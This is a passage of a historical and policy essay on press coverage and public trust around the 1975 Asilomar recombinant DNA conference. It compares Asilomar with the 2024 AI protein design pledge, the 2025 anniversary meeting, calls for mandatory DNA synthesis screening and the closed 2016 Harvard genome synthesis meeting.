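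In 2004, Berg wrote that attempts to ban the research or reverse Asilomar's recommendations had never gained enough support to succeed. This is true, but the failure of a bill is weak evidence of public trust, because senators drop bills when well-organized constituents object, and biologists had universities and Nobel laureates on their side. The outcome shows that scientists had influence in Washington, which fits Hurlbut's "acquiescence" as well as Berg's account.

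The order of events is also a problem for Berg's argument. The reporters published in 1975, most of the bills came in 1977 or later, and the bills collapsed in 1978, when researchers could point to several years of experiments. If openness had settled the matter, there should have been little demand for legislation. Berg could reply that the bills would have passed without the openness of 1975, which is possible, but nobody can test it.

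### Did publicity create the scare?

Watson's view has some support among the moratorium's organizers. Norton Zinder, one of the signers, later said that "none of us realized what would ensue." Distillations also dates the national argument from when the public read the reporters' accounts of Asilomar.

The reporters' first stories were mostly calm, and the fights in Cambridge and Ann Arbor had local causes. The fears were also older than the moratorium. Brandt writes that at a 1957 symposium on the next hundred years, the Nobel Prize-winning geneticist Hermann Muller predicted that children would one day be genetic copies of people chosen for their achievements. The *New York Times* covered the event extensively and printed a summary of his talk. By the late 1970s, molecular biologists were dismissing such ideas as speculation. Brandt finds it ironic that worried members of the public were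 by then repeating what scientists had once said.

Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, raised the same fear when he appeared with Berg on Lehrer's program in 1977. He warned of "genetic engineering of people" and said the real issue was whether to do this work at all. The change of subject frustrated Berg. But Asilomar's organizers had left that subject off their agenda, so even accurate reporting of the meeting could not have reassured people worried about it.

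Watson's claim that scientists overestimated the hazard is stronger, and few biologists today would disagree. But given what they knew in 1974, their alternative was to keep quiet, which they probably could not have done for long. *Science* had already printed a warning in 1973, and researchers were telephoning Berg for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment." If a newspaper had discovered that the field's leaders were worried and had said nothing, the public reaction might well have been worse.

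David Baltimore, another signer, told *Distillations*, "Things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did." He and Watson are both comparing what happened with what might have happened, so neither can prove his case. Baltimore's guess seems better, because too many people knew about the worry for scientists to keep it to themselves.

### Why the argument faded

By 1979 the controversy was waning, as a Canadian biologist recalled a few years later in *The Biology Business*. Newspapers had less to report. The council hearings, votes, and quarrels between famous scientists in 1976 and 1977 had made good stories even for readers who did not follow the biology. In 1978, the bills lost their backers. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of that year and again in January 1980, when it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then, it was paying for more than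 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. Reporters have very little to write about when an agency quietly loosens technical rules, unless somebody objects.

The reporters' dependence on their sources may also have played a part. In *Scientists and Journalists*, a collection, Goodell's (1986) chapter on the coverage of genetic engineering discusses gatekeeping, the process by which editors, reporters and their sources select what reaches the public. Gatekeeping could explain the silence after 1977, because reporters who relied on leading molecular biologists would have lost interest once those biologists agreed that the danger had passed, whether or not other people were still worried. The coverage in 1975 and 1976 fits this pattern, since it had followed the scientists' moods.

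But a simpler explanation is that reporters wrote less about the danger because there was less of it. Both explanations predict the same drop in coverage. To tell them apart, a historian would have to find out what critics of the research were still doing in 1978 and 1979, and whether reporters ignored hearings, reports or protests they would have covered two years earlier.

Neither explanation requires the public to have regained its trust in scientists. In 1978, the year the bills failed, only 36 percent of Americans had great confidence in the leaders of science, the lowest figure between 1973 and 1980. Most other institutions also did badly that year, so the low figure doesn't indicate a particular grievance against biologists, but it does suggest that scientists had not won back the public's trust.

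According to *The Biology Business*, the argument also revived in 1980, over patents, large-scale production and the morality of turning the techniques into a business. That October, Genentech, which Herbert Boyer had co-founded to exploit recombinant DNA, sold shares on the stock market for the first time, and their price immediately doubled. Because the argument returned so soon, the quiet of 1979 may not have rested on a settled belief that scientists could govern themselves. The arrival of companies might have unsettled even such a belief, but perhaps not within a year.

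In 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, still listed "public involvement in decisionmaking" among the issues for Congress to consider. Its advisory panel included Zinder and the lawyer Harold Green, who had both been at Asilomar. Unlike Asilomar, the panel also had a union representative, M. Sylvia Krekel of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers International Union.

### What would show that press access caused trust?

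A convincing test would have had to begin before the conference. In January 1975, pollsters could have measured trust by asking a sample of Americans whether they expected biologists to control the hazards of their work, and legitimacy by asking whether biologists had the right to set the rules by themselves. They could have asked the same people again in March, after the first stories had appeared, and then every year until 1980. They would also have needed to ask whether people had read about Asilomar and whether they knew that reporters had watched the whole meeting. If press access mattered, trust should have risen most among the people who knew about it, and within weeks.

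A rougher test would compare readers of the seven American dailies that sent reporters to Asilomar with readers elsewhere who saw only short summaries. But those dailies were published in a few large cities, which differed from smaller ones in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

Berg thinks people trusted the scientists partly because they had stopped their own experiments and partly because the press saw how they decided to resume. Even a good survey would have struggled to separate these two reasons, because readers learned of both from the same stories. The closed meeting of 1973 cannot serve as a comparison, because so few outsiders knew of it. Researchers could still separate the two reasons today by giving people one of two accounts of a scientific meeting, identical except that one mentions reporters in the room, and then asking how much they trust the result.

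Any such study would also have to rule out other causes, such as the NIH guidelines released in June 1976. Having a government agency in charge may have reassured some people, but it did not end the demand for legislation, and the fight in Congress peaked in 1977.

New safety data are a much more likely explanation. The Falmouth conference reached its reassuring conclusion about *E. coli* in 1977, and the bills lost support within about a year. In his unpublished revision, Berg wrote that scientists had changed their minds because of experience with the research. To attribute a rise in public trust after 1977 to the press's admission, a study would therefore have to show that trust also rose among people who had heard nothing of the safety results.

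The promise of medicines is harder to date. Europhysics News (October 1977) reported a European opinion survey that found medical research was the public's first priority. The article attributed this to people's expectation that they would benefit personally and to the media, especially television, which covered medical research far more than any other field. The survey was not about recombinant DNA, but it suggests that a biologist who talked about cures would find a friendly audience.

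Critics challenged the promise. One text in the record of the U.S. House hearings said that most diabetics already did well on insulin from pigs, which differs from human insulin by a single amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein. It said that animal insulin was preferable to the risk of having *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts." The new products also took longer to arrive than scientists had predicted in 1975. Berg dates their steady growth from the mid-1980s, so in 1978 Congress could only have been responding to hopes for them.

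Yet the expected benefit seems to have mattered a great deal in the long run. Berg noted in 2004 that some countries had kept genetically modified plants and animals out of their food supply but had accepted drugs made with the same techniques. He thought this paradoxical, but it makes sense if people were weighing what they stood to gain, since a sick person has much more reason to want a new drug than a shopper has to want a modified tomato. If Asilomar had earned biologists general trust, some of it should have carried over to food.

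The *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, a leading West German daily, had a reporter at Asilomar, and no British daily did. If admitting the press built trust, the German debate should have been calmer than the British one, but Brandt describes the West German controversy of the 1980s as far more intense than those in Britain, France or the United States. Memories of Nazi eugenics explain much of the difference, so the comparison shows that other influences could easily overwhelm the effect of access, not that access was useless. The newspaper's reporter, Rainer Flöhl, had a doctorate in chemistry and had heard the scientists' case for safe research at first hand. Ten years later, in a book he edited on whether genetic research was a curse or a blessing, he concluded that the essence of the human being had "never been so threatened by genetic engineering as it is today."

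## What have AI biodesign researchers pledged, and how was it reported?

On March 8, 2024, more than 90 scientists who use artificial intelligence (AI) to design proteins published ten voluntary commitments about their work. The commitments grew out of a meeting modeled on Asilomar, though the organizers' accounts of it mention no reporters. The *New York Times* covered the launch, and outlets as far away as Pakistan and Taiwan relayed its story under headlines about biological weapons. Other groups issued statements in 2025. By June 2026, campaigners were asking Congress to require the DNA screening that the scientists had promised to support.

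### From a computer file to a protein

AI biodesign is the use of AI models to design proteins, genomes and other biological parts. The 2024 commitments concern proteins, the chains of amino acids that carry out many of the functions of living cells. Each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. A designer starts with a task, such as blocking a virus, and looks for a chain that would fold into the right shape to perform it.

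Deep learning, in which software finds patterns in large collections of data, has made this search much faster. At the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, it has improved accuracy and speed at least tenfold for some problems, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI*.

The result is still only a computer file. To make the protein, a researcher works out a DNA sequence that encodes it, usually orders that DNA from a company, and puts it into cells that use it to build the protein. The last step is the kind of recombinant DNA work that biologists argued about in 1975.

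In a January 2024 essay for *Science*, *Protein design meets biosecurity* (Baker and Church, 2024), the institute's director, David Baker, and the Harvard geneticist George Church described what the new methods could do, giving the example of SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine and the first approved drug to come from computational protein design. The proteins often have no detectable resemblance to any known protein, and DNA has become cheaper and quicker to make. But if companies that check DNA orders for dangerous sequences look only for a resemblance to known toxins, they could miss a new protein that does the same harm.

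The scientists at Asilomar worried mainly about accidents, but protein designers also have to consider deliberate misuse. UW Medicine's news release *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024) said people feared that AI might produce dangerous products "either through carelessness or malevolence." Training and better equipment can help a laboratory guard against its own carelessness, but they would not stop an outsider who downloads its software from misusing it.

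### The Seattle summit

The institute held its summit in Seattle on October 25, 2023, a week before a British government summit on AI safety. It invited protein scientists, funders, and specialists in cybersecurity, emergency response and the screening of DNA orders. The White House science office sent representatives, and the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* also lists ethicists and science publishers. The group was more varied than the one at Asilomar.

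GeekWire (2024), a Seattle technology news site, reported that Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, called the 1975 conference "our explicit model for the summit." The organizers do not seem to have copied Asilomar's arrangements for the press, since neither of the institute's accounts mentions journalists. A reporter may still have attended, but organizers who had Asilomar in mind would probably have mentioned it.

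The accounts also do not record who disagreed with whom. According to the institute, the participants discussed how to maximize innovation while minimizing risk, while MR Online, a political magazine's website, said they focused on whether protein design needed regulation and how much. Both descriptions could be accurate. Unlike Asilomar, the Seattle summit seems to have no reporter's account to compare with the institute's.

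Researchers at the summit promised to help develop voluntary guidelines and share them with the public. In January 2024, the Institute for Protein Design's *David Baker and George Church call for enhanced controls on DNA synthesis* (2024) said that conversations there had inspired the *Science* essay and that the guidelines were still being developed. The essay warned that "overly restrictive AI regulations" could hold back protein design. Paul Berg and his colleagues had gone to Asilomar with a similar fear of what outsiders might impose on them.

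Ten people prepared *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design* (Carter, Curtis, Emerson and colleagues, 2024). Only two of them, Jeffrey Gray of Johns Hopkins University and Alexander Rives of New York University, signed it. Five others are listed separately as supporters, including Claudia Emerson, who works on ethics at McMaster University in Canada, and Andrew Hebbeler of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines. The five organizers who wrote the Asilomar statement were all scientists. The 2024 group included people who knew more about policy, but most of the ten would not have to change how they ran a laboratory.

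Haydon was also one of the ten. He helped write the pledge, produced the material that UW Medicine adapted for its news release, and answered GeekWire's questions. A press officer can properly do all this, and he presumably understood the document well. But reporters who wanted to know what the scientists had agreed to had not seen the discussions and were relying on someone whose job was to present the agreement well.

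### What the signatories promised

The pledge suggests several ways to keep each of its ten commitments. The table gives one example for each:

| The signatories will | One suggested way to do it |
|---|---|
| 1. Work for the benefit of society and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Work with governments and funders to keep research in line with these goals |
| 2. Support responses to outbreaks and other emergencies | Join a team developing vaccines or medicines |
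| 3. Buy DNA only from providers that screen orders to the industry's standard | Keep and share a list of such providers |
| 4. Support better ways to screen DNA orders | Build AI tools that detect hazardous molecules |
| 5. Keep evaluating their software and seek to reduce meaningful risks | Limit the release of systems with risks they cannot resolve |
| 6. Support better methods of evaluation | Help develop shared tests |
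| 7. Review capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Invite regulators as well as scientists |
| 8. Report concerning research practices | Tell the authorities when someone breaks the law |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Disclose risks when they publish software |
| 10. Revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Discuss them with students and trainees |

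The third commitment, to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, is the most definite, because an outsider could check it by asking a laboratory which companies it uses. Most of the others are much harder to test. Three of the ten promise only to "support" something, and signatories may carry out each commitment "in ways that are appropriate for them." Two scientists could therefore both claim to have kept the fifth commitment, even if one had paid outside experts to test a model for months and the other had spent an afternoon thinking about it.

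Unlike the 1974 moratorium, which called for everyone to stop two specific types of experiment, the 2024 pledge lists no experiment, organism or AI model to avoid. Its signatories said that the benefits of current technology "far outweigh the potential for harm," so in their view there was nothing to stop. They left room for stricter measures by promising to revise the document as the field advanced.

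The signatories also favored publishing software and methods by default, restricting access only to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks." They wrote that experts in the field should assess those risks, and that nobody should overstate them or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. They promised to consult people with different views and to tell the public about risks as well as benefits, but they did not give anyone else a vote on whether to release a model.

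Baker thought regulation should come later in the process. In a quotation from the *Times* story, repeated in OODA Loop's *Dozens of top scientists sign effort to prevent A.I. bioweapons*, he argues that a designer still has to "move the design from the computer into the real world." His point is sound, since no protein can hurt anyone until somebody makes it, but regulating at that stage places the legal burden on companies that sell DNA and leaves the designers' own software to their voluntary promises.

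OODA Loop, a security-industry site, said the biologists "aim to regulate" the equipment used to make genetic material. That phrase makes the document sound stronger than it is. The signatories agreed to be careful customers and to help improve screening, and the text lists support for mandatory screening only as one option. The organizers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce any of the commitments and that signing did not imply endorsement by the signer's institution.

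### Who signed

At first, more than 90 scientists signed, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024), an early version of GeekWire's story. GeekWire later changed the figure to more than 100, and UW Medicine said the signatories came from more than 20 countries. A week after the launch, Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that develop protein-modeling software together, put the total at 154 leading scientists from 28 countries in *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024). Its examples of these scientists included Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, and Raj Panjabi, a former White House health official. Both appear on the pledge's list of supporters, so the 154 may include supporters as well as signatories. By April 24, 2025, the list of signatories alone had 186 names.

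The organizers kept the lists separate because they wanted people who develop AI for predicting or designing biological molecules to sign the commitments. Anyone else could sign as a supporter. LeCun's name gave the launch some celebrity, but he signed as a supporter and had not promised to do anything about protein design. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Frances Arnold, Church, and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz signed the commitments.

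Many signatories work for companies, including Merck, Moderna, Ginkgo Bioworks and Generate Biomedicines. This is an improvement on the Asilomar rules, which were initially voluntary for companies, although the 2024 signatures bind individuals and not their employers. GeekWire noticed that nobody from Google DeepMind had signed at first. The absence was conspicuous because DeepMind had used its AlphaFold program to predict the structures of more than 200 million proteins. A spokesperson said DeepMind had consulted outside experts before releasing AlphaFold. By April 2025, two of its researchers, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi, were on the list.

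Six signatories gave addresses in China, which had sent nobody to Asilomar in 1975. None gave an address in Africa, but several people at African health organizations signed as supporters, including Nicaise Ndembi of the Africa Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The pledge says that protein design should have "broad stakeholder input," but its lists include people at African organizations only as supporters of promises made by scientists elsewhere.

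### Thirteen stories about the launch

The organizers unveiled the pledge in Boston at Winter RosettaCon, a protein design conference, and issued a news release. The text was already final, and they had no dispute to show reporters. Berg's committee had also presented a finished proposal in July 1974, but most newspaper readers were hearing about the hazard for the first time. By the time of the 2024 pledge, the head of an AI company had already warned Congress about biological attacks.

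Two web searches give a rough measure of the coverage. One used the words "scientists sign pledge AI protein design bioweapons March 2024," and the other used the name of the pledge's website with the beginning of its title. They found at least thirteen items about the launch, not counting the organizers' own pages, the original *Times* story and the early copy of GeekWire's. Six appeared in the technology and AI press and five on general news sites, four of those in Pakistan. The other two are OODA Loop's brief and MR Online's article.

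The count of thirteen items is a minimum, because search engines miss broadcasts, printed pages and articles behind paywalls, and it leaves out at least one news story in a scientific journal. A search of a full news database would probably find more. The first search also included the word "bioweapons," so it was more likely to find stories that used it. The items help show how the news traveled, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much of the world's press ignored it.

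Five of them relayed the *Times* story. The discussion site Slashdot reposted its opening in *Dozens of Top Scientists Sign Effort To Prevent AI Bioweapons*, and the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News ran the same opening in *90 scientists sign letter aimed at preventing AI bioweapons*. A Taiwanese newspaper printed it in English and Chinese, a Ukrainian technology site summarized it, and OODA Loop quoted from it. The *Times*'s opening thus reached readers in at least four countries.

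The *Times* story began with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had told Congress the previous year that AI could soon help unskilled people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Senators from both parties were alarmed, and researchers debated how serious the threat was. The story mentioned the scientists' agreement only after this, introducing its signatories with the words "Now, over 90 biologists." This was a sensible way for a general newspaper to explain why readers should care about protein design, but it made the pledge look like a response to a warning about chatbots and amateurs, when its text is mainly about specialists, their software and their DNA suppliers.

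Other outlets strengthened the link when they retold the story. Mezha.Media's *More than 90 leading scientists want to reduce the risk* (2024) says the scientists' action "was a response to concerns expressed by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei." The pledge itself gives the Seattle summit as its origin and does not mention him. The scientists may well have had his testimony in mind, since he had given it only a few months before they met, but the *Times* story opens by placing the two events side by side without saying that one caused the other. In Taiwan, United Daily News' headline, *紐時賞析/美國會憂AI生化武器問世 頂尖科學家簽協議規範研究發展*, mentioned Congress's fear of AI weapons before the scientists' agreement.

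At least seven of the thirteen headlines mention biological weapons. One of them, WE News' *Scientists pledge to prevent misuse of AI bioweapons*, oddly seems to imply that such weapons have a proper use. An eighth item, from BOL News (2024) in Pakistan, mentions them in its first sentence, which also calls the pledge a "groundbreaking development." The word "weapon" does not appear in the pledge's principles or commitments, which refer to misuse, harm and "hazardous biomolecules." The search terms account for some of the emphasis on weapons. The journalists did not invent it, because the university's news release had already named bioweapons among the products people feared.

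Some outlets stayed very close to the pledge's wording. A second Dunya News item, *Scientists pledge to prevent use of AI bioweapons*, seems to have replaced the pledge's words with synonyms. "Unprecedented opportunities" became "unprecedented avenues," and "immense potential" became "substantial potential." DailyAI's *Researchers create voluntary safety rules for AI protein design* (2024) repeated the claim that the commitments were "specific, actionable." Readers could learn fairly accurately from such stories what the scientists had promised, but not how good the promises were.

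GeekWire did more, asking whether the statement would have any impact, since nobody would enforce it, and approaching DeepMind about the missing signatures. Haydon replied that implementation was "the next and most important step" and that he expected researchers to work closely with funders, publishers and policymakers. This was a reasonable answer on the first day, but it showed that the promises did not yet have the kind of backing that federal grants gave the 1975 rules.

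*Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, from DeepLearning.AI's AI newsletter, was the most openly critical of the thirteen. It described the commitments as "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions," which is fair to most of the ten but understates how concrete the promise about buying DNA is. It also said the pledge might reassure the public and "forestall onerous regulations." It presented this as a benefit, while critics of Asilomar have complained about much the same effect.

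The launch was therefore not obscure, and the coverage was less fragmented than a list of scattered websites suggests, because so much of it came from one newspaper. The *Times* interviewed Baker, and GeekWire questioned Haydon and DeepMind, but no reporter had independent knowledge of how the scientists had reached their agreement or what they had rejected.

Most of the stories covered the pledge as AI news. GeekWire reported it alongside the promises that seven technology companies had made to the White House in 2023 and new AI task forces at the university and in the state legislature. The Decoder, a German AI news site, summarized the pledge and then turned to a study by OpenAI. A reader could easily have taken the pledge for one more promise from the AI industry. Haydon objected to that view, telling GeekWire that rules suitable for large language models would not necessarily work in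 chemistry or molecular biology.

The pledge also mentions curing numerous diseases, finding sustainable energy and slowing climate change, and in the news release Baker promises new vaccines, medicines and sustainable materials. In the autumn of 1975, newspapers had likewise covered both the promise and the dangers of genetic engineering. But the 2024 headlines found in these searches mostly focused on the dangers.

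All thirteen items were about the launch, so none could show whether the signatories had kept their word. A reporter could check later, without attending any meeting, by asking a sample of the 186 signatories where they bought their DNA and whether those companies screened orders. She could also check whether they had published risk assessments for the protein design software they had released since March 2024.

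### What the organizers did next

The people behind the pledge kept meeting. In a public comment on the safety of AI models in chemistry and biology, Rosetta Commons (2025) drew on a roundtable in Washington in August 2024, a workshop in Copenhagen that November, and a survey of its members. At a meeting of scientists and policymakers in January 2025, CEPI and other organizations renewed their support for the pledge (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). A workshop the next day led to recommended actions on matters such as screening, according to its report, *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*.

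These meetings are good evidence that the organizers took the seventh commitment seriously, since it called for regular reviews of the field. They are much weaker evidence of what individual signatories did. The attendance record of a laboratory director who signed in March 2024 doesn't show whether that director bought DNA carefully or tested every model before release.

The seventh commitment also asks for "secure" meetings, and the pledge warns against creating "roadmaps for misuse." This is understandable, because scientists who find a weakness in DNA screening should not explain it in front of a reporter before anyone has fixed it. At Asilomar, participants could describe their worst fears with tape recorders running because the experiments were difficult and few laboratories could do them. Protein designers have a stronger reason for secrecy, but that secrecy will make it harder for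 outsiders to learn whether the review was serious.

### Reporters return to Asilomar

Reporters returned to the subject for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference, but they often did not cover AI. About 300 people met at Asilomar from February 23 to 26, 2025, for "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology," which had AI as one of its five themes. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), the attendees came from six continents, and the journalists among them worked for *Science*, *Nature*, *The Economist*, the *New York Times* and *The New Yorker*.

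Just before the 2025 meeting, Stevens and Newman, two critics of the biotechnology industry, described its press rules in *Asilomar déjà vu?* (2025). Reporters had to register and identify themselves, and the organizers "encouraged" them to publish nothing until the end. That request was looser than the outright embargo on the sixteen reporters of 1975. But any working discussion in 2025 could go off the record, whereas the 1975 reporters could eventually print whatever they heard. For someone trying to learn how scientists argue, the off-the-record rule is the worse restriction, because it still applies after the meeting ends.

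National Public Radio (NPR) covered the meeting while it was under way. Its February 24 radio report, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits* (Greenfieldboyce, 2025), explained the original conference, the hazards of "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), and microbes designed to live outdoors. A longer written version appeared on local stations' websites, including Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025). Neither version mentions AI, although NPR interviewed a leader of the AI theme, Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan. He said that researchers should not be the only people with a say in how science moves forward.

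Mirror life suits radio better than AI-designed proteins do, because its danger can be explained in two sentences and a group of scientists had just called for a moratorium on it. NPR's reporter was also previewing the meeting, so she could not describe discussions that had barely begun. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who had been at Asilomar in 1975, told her he remembered scientists lining up at the only payphone to tell colleagues at home about the advances they had just heard of. Unlike the reporters, the scientists were free to share the news.

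*Science* opened its report, extracted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2025), with a striking scene that the organizers had arranged on the beach. About 75 people stood in a circle around four dancers and threw sand into a pit to "bury" the old conference. The magazine then turned to the problems facing biology. The institute's accounts of the Seattle summit don't mention any dancing.

Other outlets questioned whether the meeting had the right to decide anything. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) published an open statement that scientists must not regulate themselves. Stevens and Newman reported that the organizers had invited some critics but turned away at least one, a practicing scientist. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication critical of genetically modified crops, called the meeting a "closed-door event" for selected participants. The organizers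 did hold a three-hour public session on the first afternoon, which the Pacific Grove Chamber of Commerce's *Spirit of Asilomar* (2025) advertised. Local residents could listen and ask questions, but the session came before the expert meeting, so they could not follow what the experts did there.

Cobb, who took part, thought that no single writer could capture an event with so many parallel sessions, and he did not expect to match Michael Rogers's *Rolling Stone* article about 1975. The original conference had one subject and ended with a vote, while this one ended without a decision. Participants spent the next three months writing and revising short documents called "entreaties," and 27 entreaties won endorsements from at least a tenth of the attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025).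 An entreaty could therefore appear with about 30 names even if most attendees disagreed with it. This preserved minority opinions well, but it gave editors no obvious headline.

Cobb thought the entreaty on AI was the most detailed. It suggested levels of access to data, modeled on the biosafety levels that grew out of the 1975 conference, with the tightest controls on the most dangerous information. It also called for screening that could recognize harmful molecules nobody had seen before, and for confidential records of DNA orders. It set out steps for governing the whole field, whereas the 2024 pledge relied on its endorsers' promises about their own conduct.

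Reporters could also have used a case from the AI discussions at Asilomar. Evo 2 is a large AI model trained on genomes that can write new genetic sequences. As a precaution, its developers left viruses that infect people out of the training data. Within a month of publication, a user had put such data back in and posted the altered model online. Rice University's account concludes that safety by design will fail without enforceable shared rules. The case also lends some support to Baker's view that DNA orders are a better checkpoint than software, but it is an equally strong reason for care before releasing a model, because its developers cannot recall it.

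Rice announced the entreaties in June, and Cobb's essay appeared in the *Los Angeles Review of Books* that September. So an organizer's university and a participant explained the meeting's results, much as the institute had explained its own summit. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, written for Rice's magazine, Cernea Clark (2025) did report some disappointment. One Rice scientist told her that "some were frustrated we didn't get further," though he saw the meeting as the first leg of a relay race.

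### From a promise to a request for a law

Further statements on AI and biology followed in 2025, but they differed from the Boston pledge. AIBIO (2025), a research network, did make promises about its own conduct, saying its members had a "very special responsibility" and would consider the effects of their work on society and the environment from the outset. These promises were even more general than most of the 2024 commitments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a nonprofit group, published its *Statement on biosecurity risks at the convergence of AI* with signatures from policy specialists as well as scientists. The signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the microbiologist David Relman, and people at institutions in India, Nigeria and China. Two others, Claire Qureshi and Jaime Yassif, had also supported the protein designers' pledge, so the same small circle was writing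 and endorsing several of these texts.

Writers still usually introduced the subject with warnings from AI companies. Before an international AI summit in New Delhi, NTI opened a call for action by saying that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all warned that people could misuse their models to cause biological harm. The *Times* had opened its 2024 story in nearly the same way. The warnings are newsworthy because companies seldom advertise the dangers of their own products. The companies are also far better known than any protein laboratory, which helps explain why a writer would begin with their warnings.

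In June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter *In support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asked Congress to act in its current session to require screening of DNA orders. It said that AI systems now outperformed PhD virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures, but acknowledged that the evidence on present-day danger was "genuinely mixed." The trade publication GEN reproduced the letter as *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* and named the Institute for Progress as another main organizer.

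A law would reach people whom the 2024 pledge could not. The pledge's third commitment works when a conscientious scientist chooses a conscientious supplier, but someone planning an attack would not have signed and could look for a company that does not check its orders. According to HLTH (2026), the letter's supporters wanted every supplier to verify its customers, screen their orders and keep records, and similar rules for makers of the machines that produce DNA. They also said many responsible companies already did this voluntarily.

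HLTH, a health-industry publication, presented the letter as part of the growing attention to AI and biotechnology. The letter had encouraged this framing by discussing AI and virologists, although it later states that the case for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI."

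## Does a scientific pledge need press scrutiny to be legitimate?

Press scrutiny can help people judge whether scientists are keeping a pledge, but it cannot give the scientists the right to decide what risks others will bear. A researcher who promises to buy DNA only from companies that screen their orders doesn't need anyone else's consent, because she is limiting only her own conduct. The signatories of the 2024 protein design pledge claimed more than control over their own conduct when they agreed to publish their software by default and said that experts in the field should assess its risks. If the experts are wrong, the harm could fall on people who have never heard of the pledge.

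The scientists at Asilomar gave the press far more to work with than the protein designers did:

| | Asilomar, 1975 | Protein design pledge, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters present | Sixteen | None mentioned in the organizers' accounts |
| Conditions on them | No copy until the end, no broadcasting of tapes | None known |
| Length of access | Four days | Interviews around the launch |
| First coverage | After the vote, by reporters who had heard the argument | At the launch, from a finished text |
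| Follow-up | At least seven of the sixteen wrote on the subject again by the end of 1976 | None among the thirteen items found |
| Local site that citizens could regulate | Harvard's planned laboratory in Cambridge | None for the software |
| Official rule that followed | NIH interim rules the next day, full guidelines in June 1976 | US policy on buying DNA, November 2026 |

Reporters did attend the fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, but it produced no single pledge for them to follow up.

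### How reporting could enforce a promise

Reporters record what scientists have pledged to do and which scientists pledged it. Later, a rival, a former student or another reporter compares the pledge with what happened in the laboratory. If a newspaper reports that a signatory broke the pledge, that scientist may lose grants, collaborators or a good reputation, and the other signatories have a reason to be more careful.

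This can only work if the promise is specific enough to break, others can see the breach, and the person who breaks it minds being caught. Most of the ten commitments in the 2024 pledge are not that specific. A technician in 1975 could see whether a colleague was still pipetting cultures by mouth, but nobody can tell by watching whether a colleague has evaluated an AI model properly. A professor who depends on grants minds being caught a great deal, but someone who wants to make a weapon would not have signed in the first place.

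The pledge relies partly on colleagues to notice breaches. Its eighth commitment is to report concerning research practices, an idea the Institute for Protein Design had proposed at the Seattle summit in October 2023. Colleagues know much more than reporters about what happens in a laboratory, but they also have more to lose by talking.

Even if all of this worked perfectly, it would show only that the signatories had kept their word. People could reasonably trust them more and still think someone else should have decided when to release the software.

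### The closed meeting at Harvard

On May 10, 2016, more than 130 scientists, business people, lawyers and ethicists met at Harvard Medical School to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The organizers included George Church, who would sign the protein design pledge eight years later. Two critics explained what was at stake in *Should We Synthesize a Human Genome?* (Endy and Zoloth, 2016). The genome would go into a cell in a dish, which is far from making a person. But the price of assembling DNA had fallen from four dollars a letter to three cents since 2003, so the raw material for a human genome would cost about $90 million instead of $12 billion.

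The organizers had planned to stream the meeting live. According to *What does it mean for researchers, journalists and the public*, an article in The Conversation by a synthetic biology researcher, they had also sent a paper on the project to a journal, whose editors delayed it to ask for more on the ethical, social and legal issues. The journal's embargo barred the authors from discussing the paper publicly before it came out. Dozens of guests were already on their way, so the organizers went ahead but shut out most journalists. At least one, Simone Ross of Techonomy Media, attended.

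Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, revealed the day before the meeting that it would be closed. According to Boston magazine's *Harvard Held a Closed Meeting on Genome Synthesis*, he posted the part of the invitation that forbade guests to invite journalists or tweet, and told the organizers that if they needed secrecy, "you are doing something wrong." Endy did not oppose the technology; he had co-founded a DNA synthesis company with Church.

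Coverage then focused on the secrecy. Some outlets illustrated their stories with pictures from *Blade Runner*, and a blogger compared the guests to "Bond villains." The researcher who wrote for The Conversation thought much of this was misleading. There was no way to transplant an artificial genome into human cells, and the world's yearly output of synthetic DNA would not have been enough to print one human genome. A reporter in the room could have quickly learned both facts, so the organizers are partly to blame for the bad coverage.

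Their reason for closing the meeting was also weak. Gizmodo pointed out at the time that journals often show reporters papers before publication, and that reporters are used to holding a story until an agreed date. The organizers could have asked for the same promise the sixteen reporters gave at Asilomar. Church later told the health news site STAT that he was not sure closing the meeting had been "the best idea."

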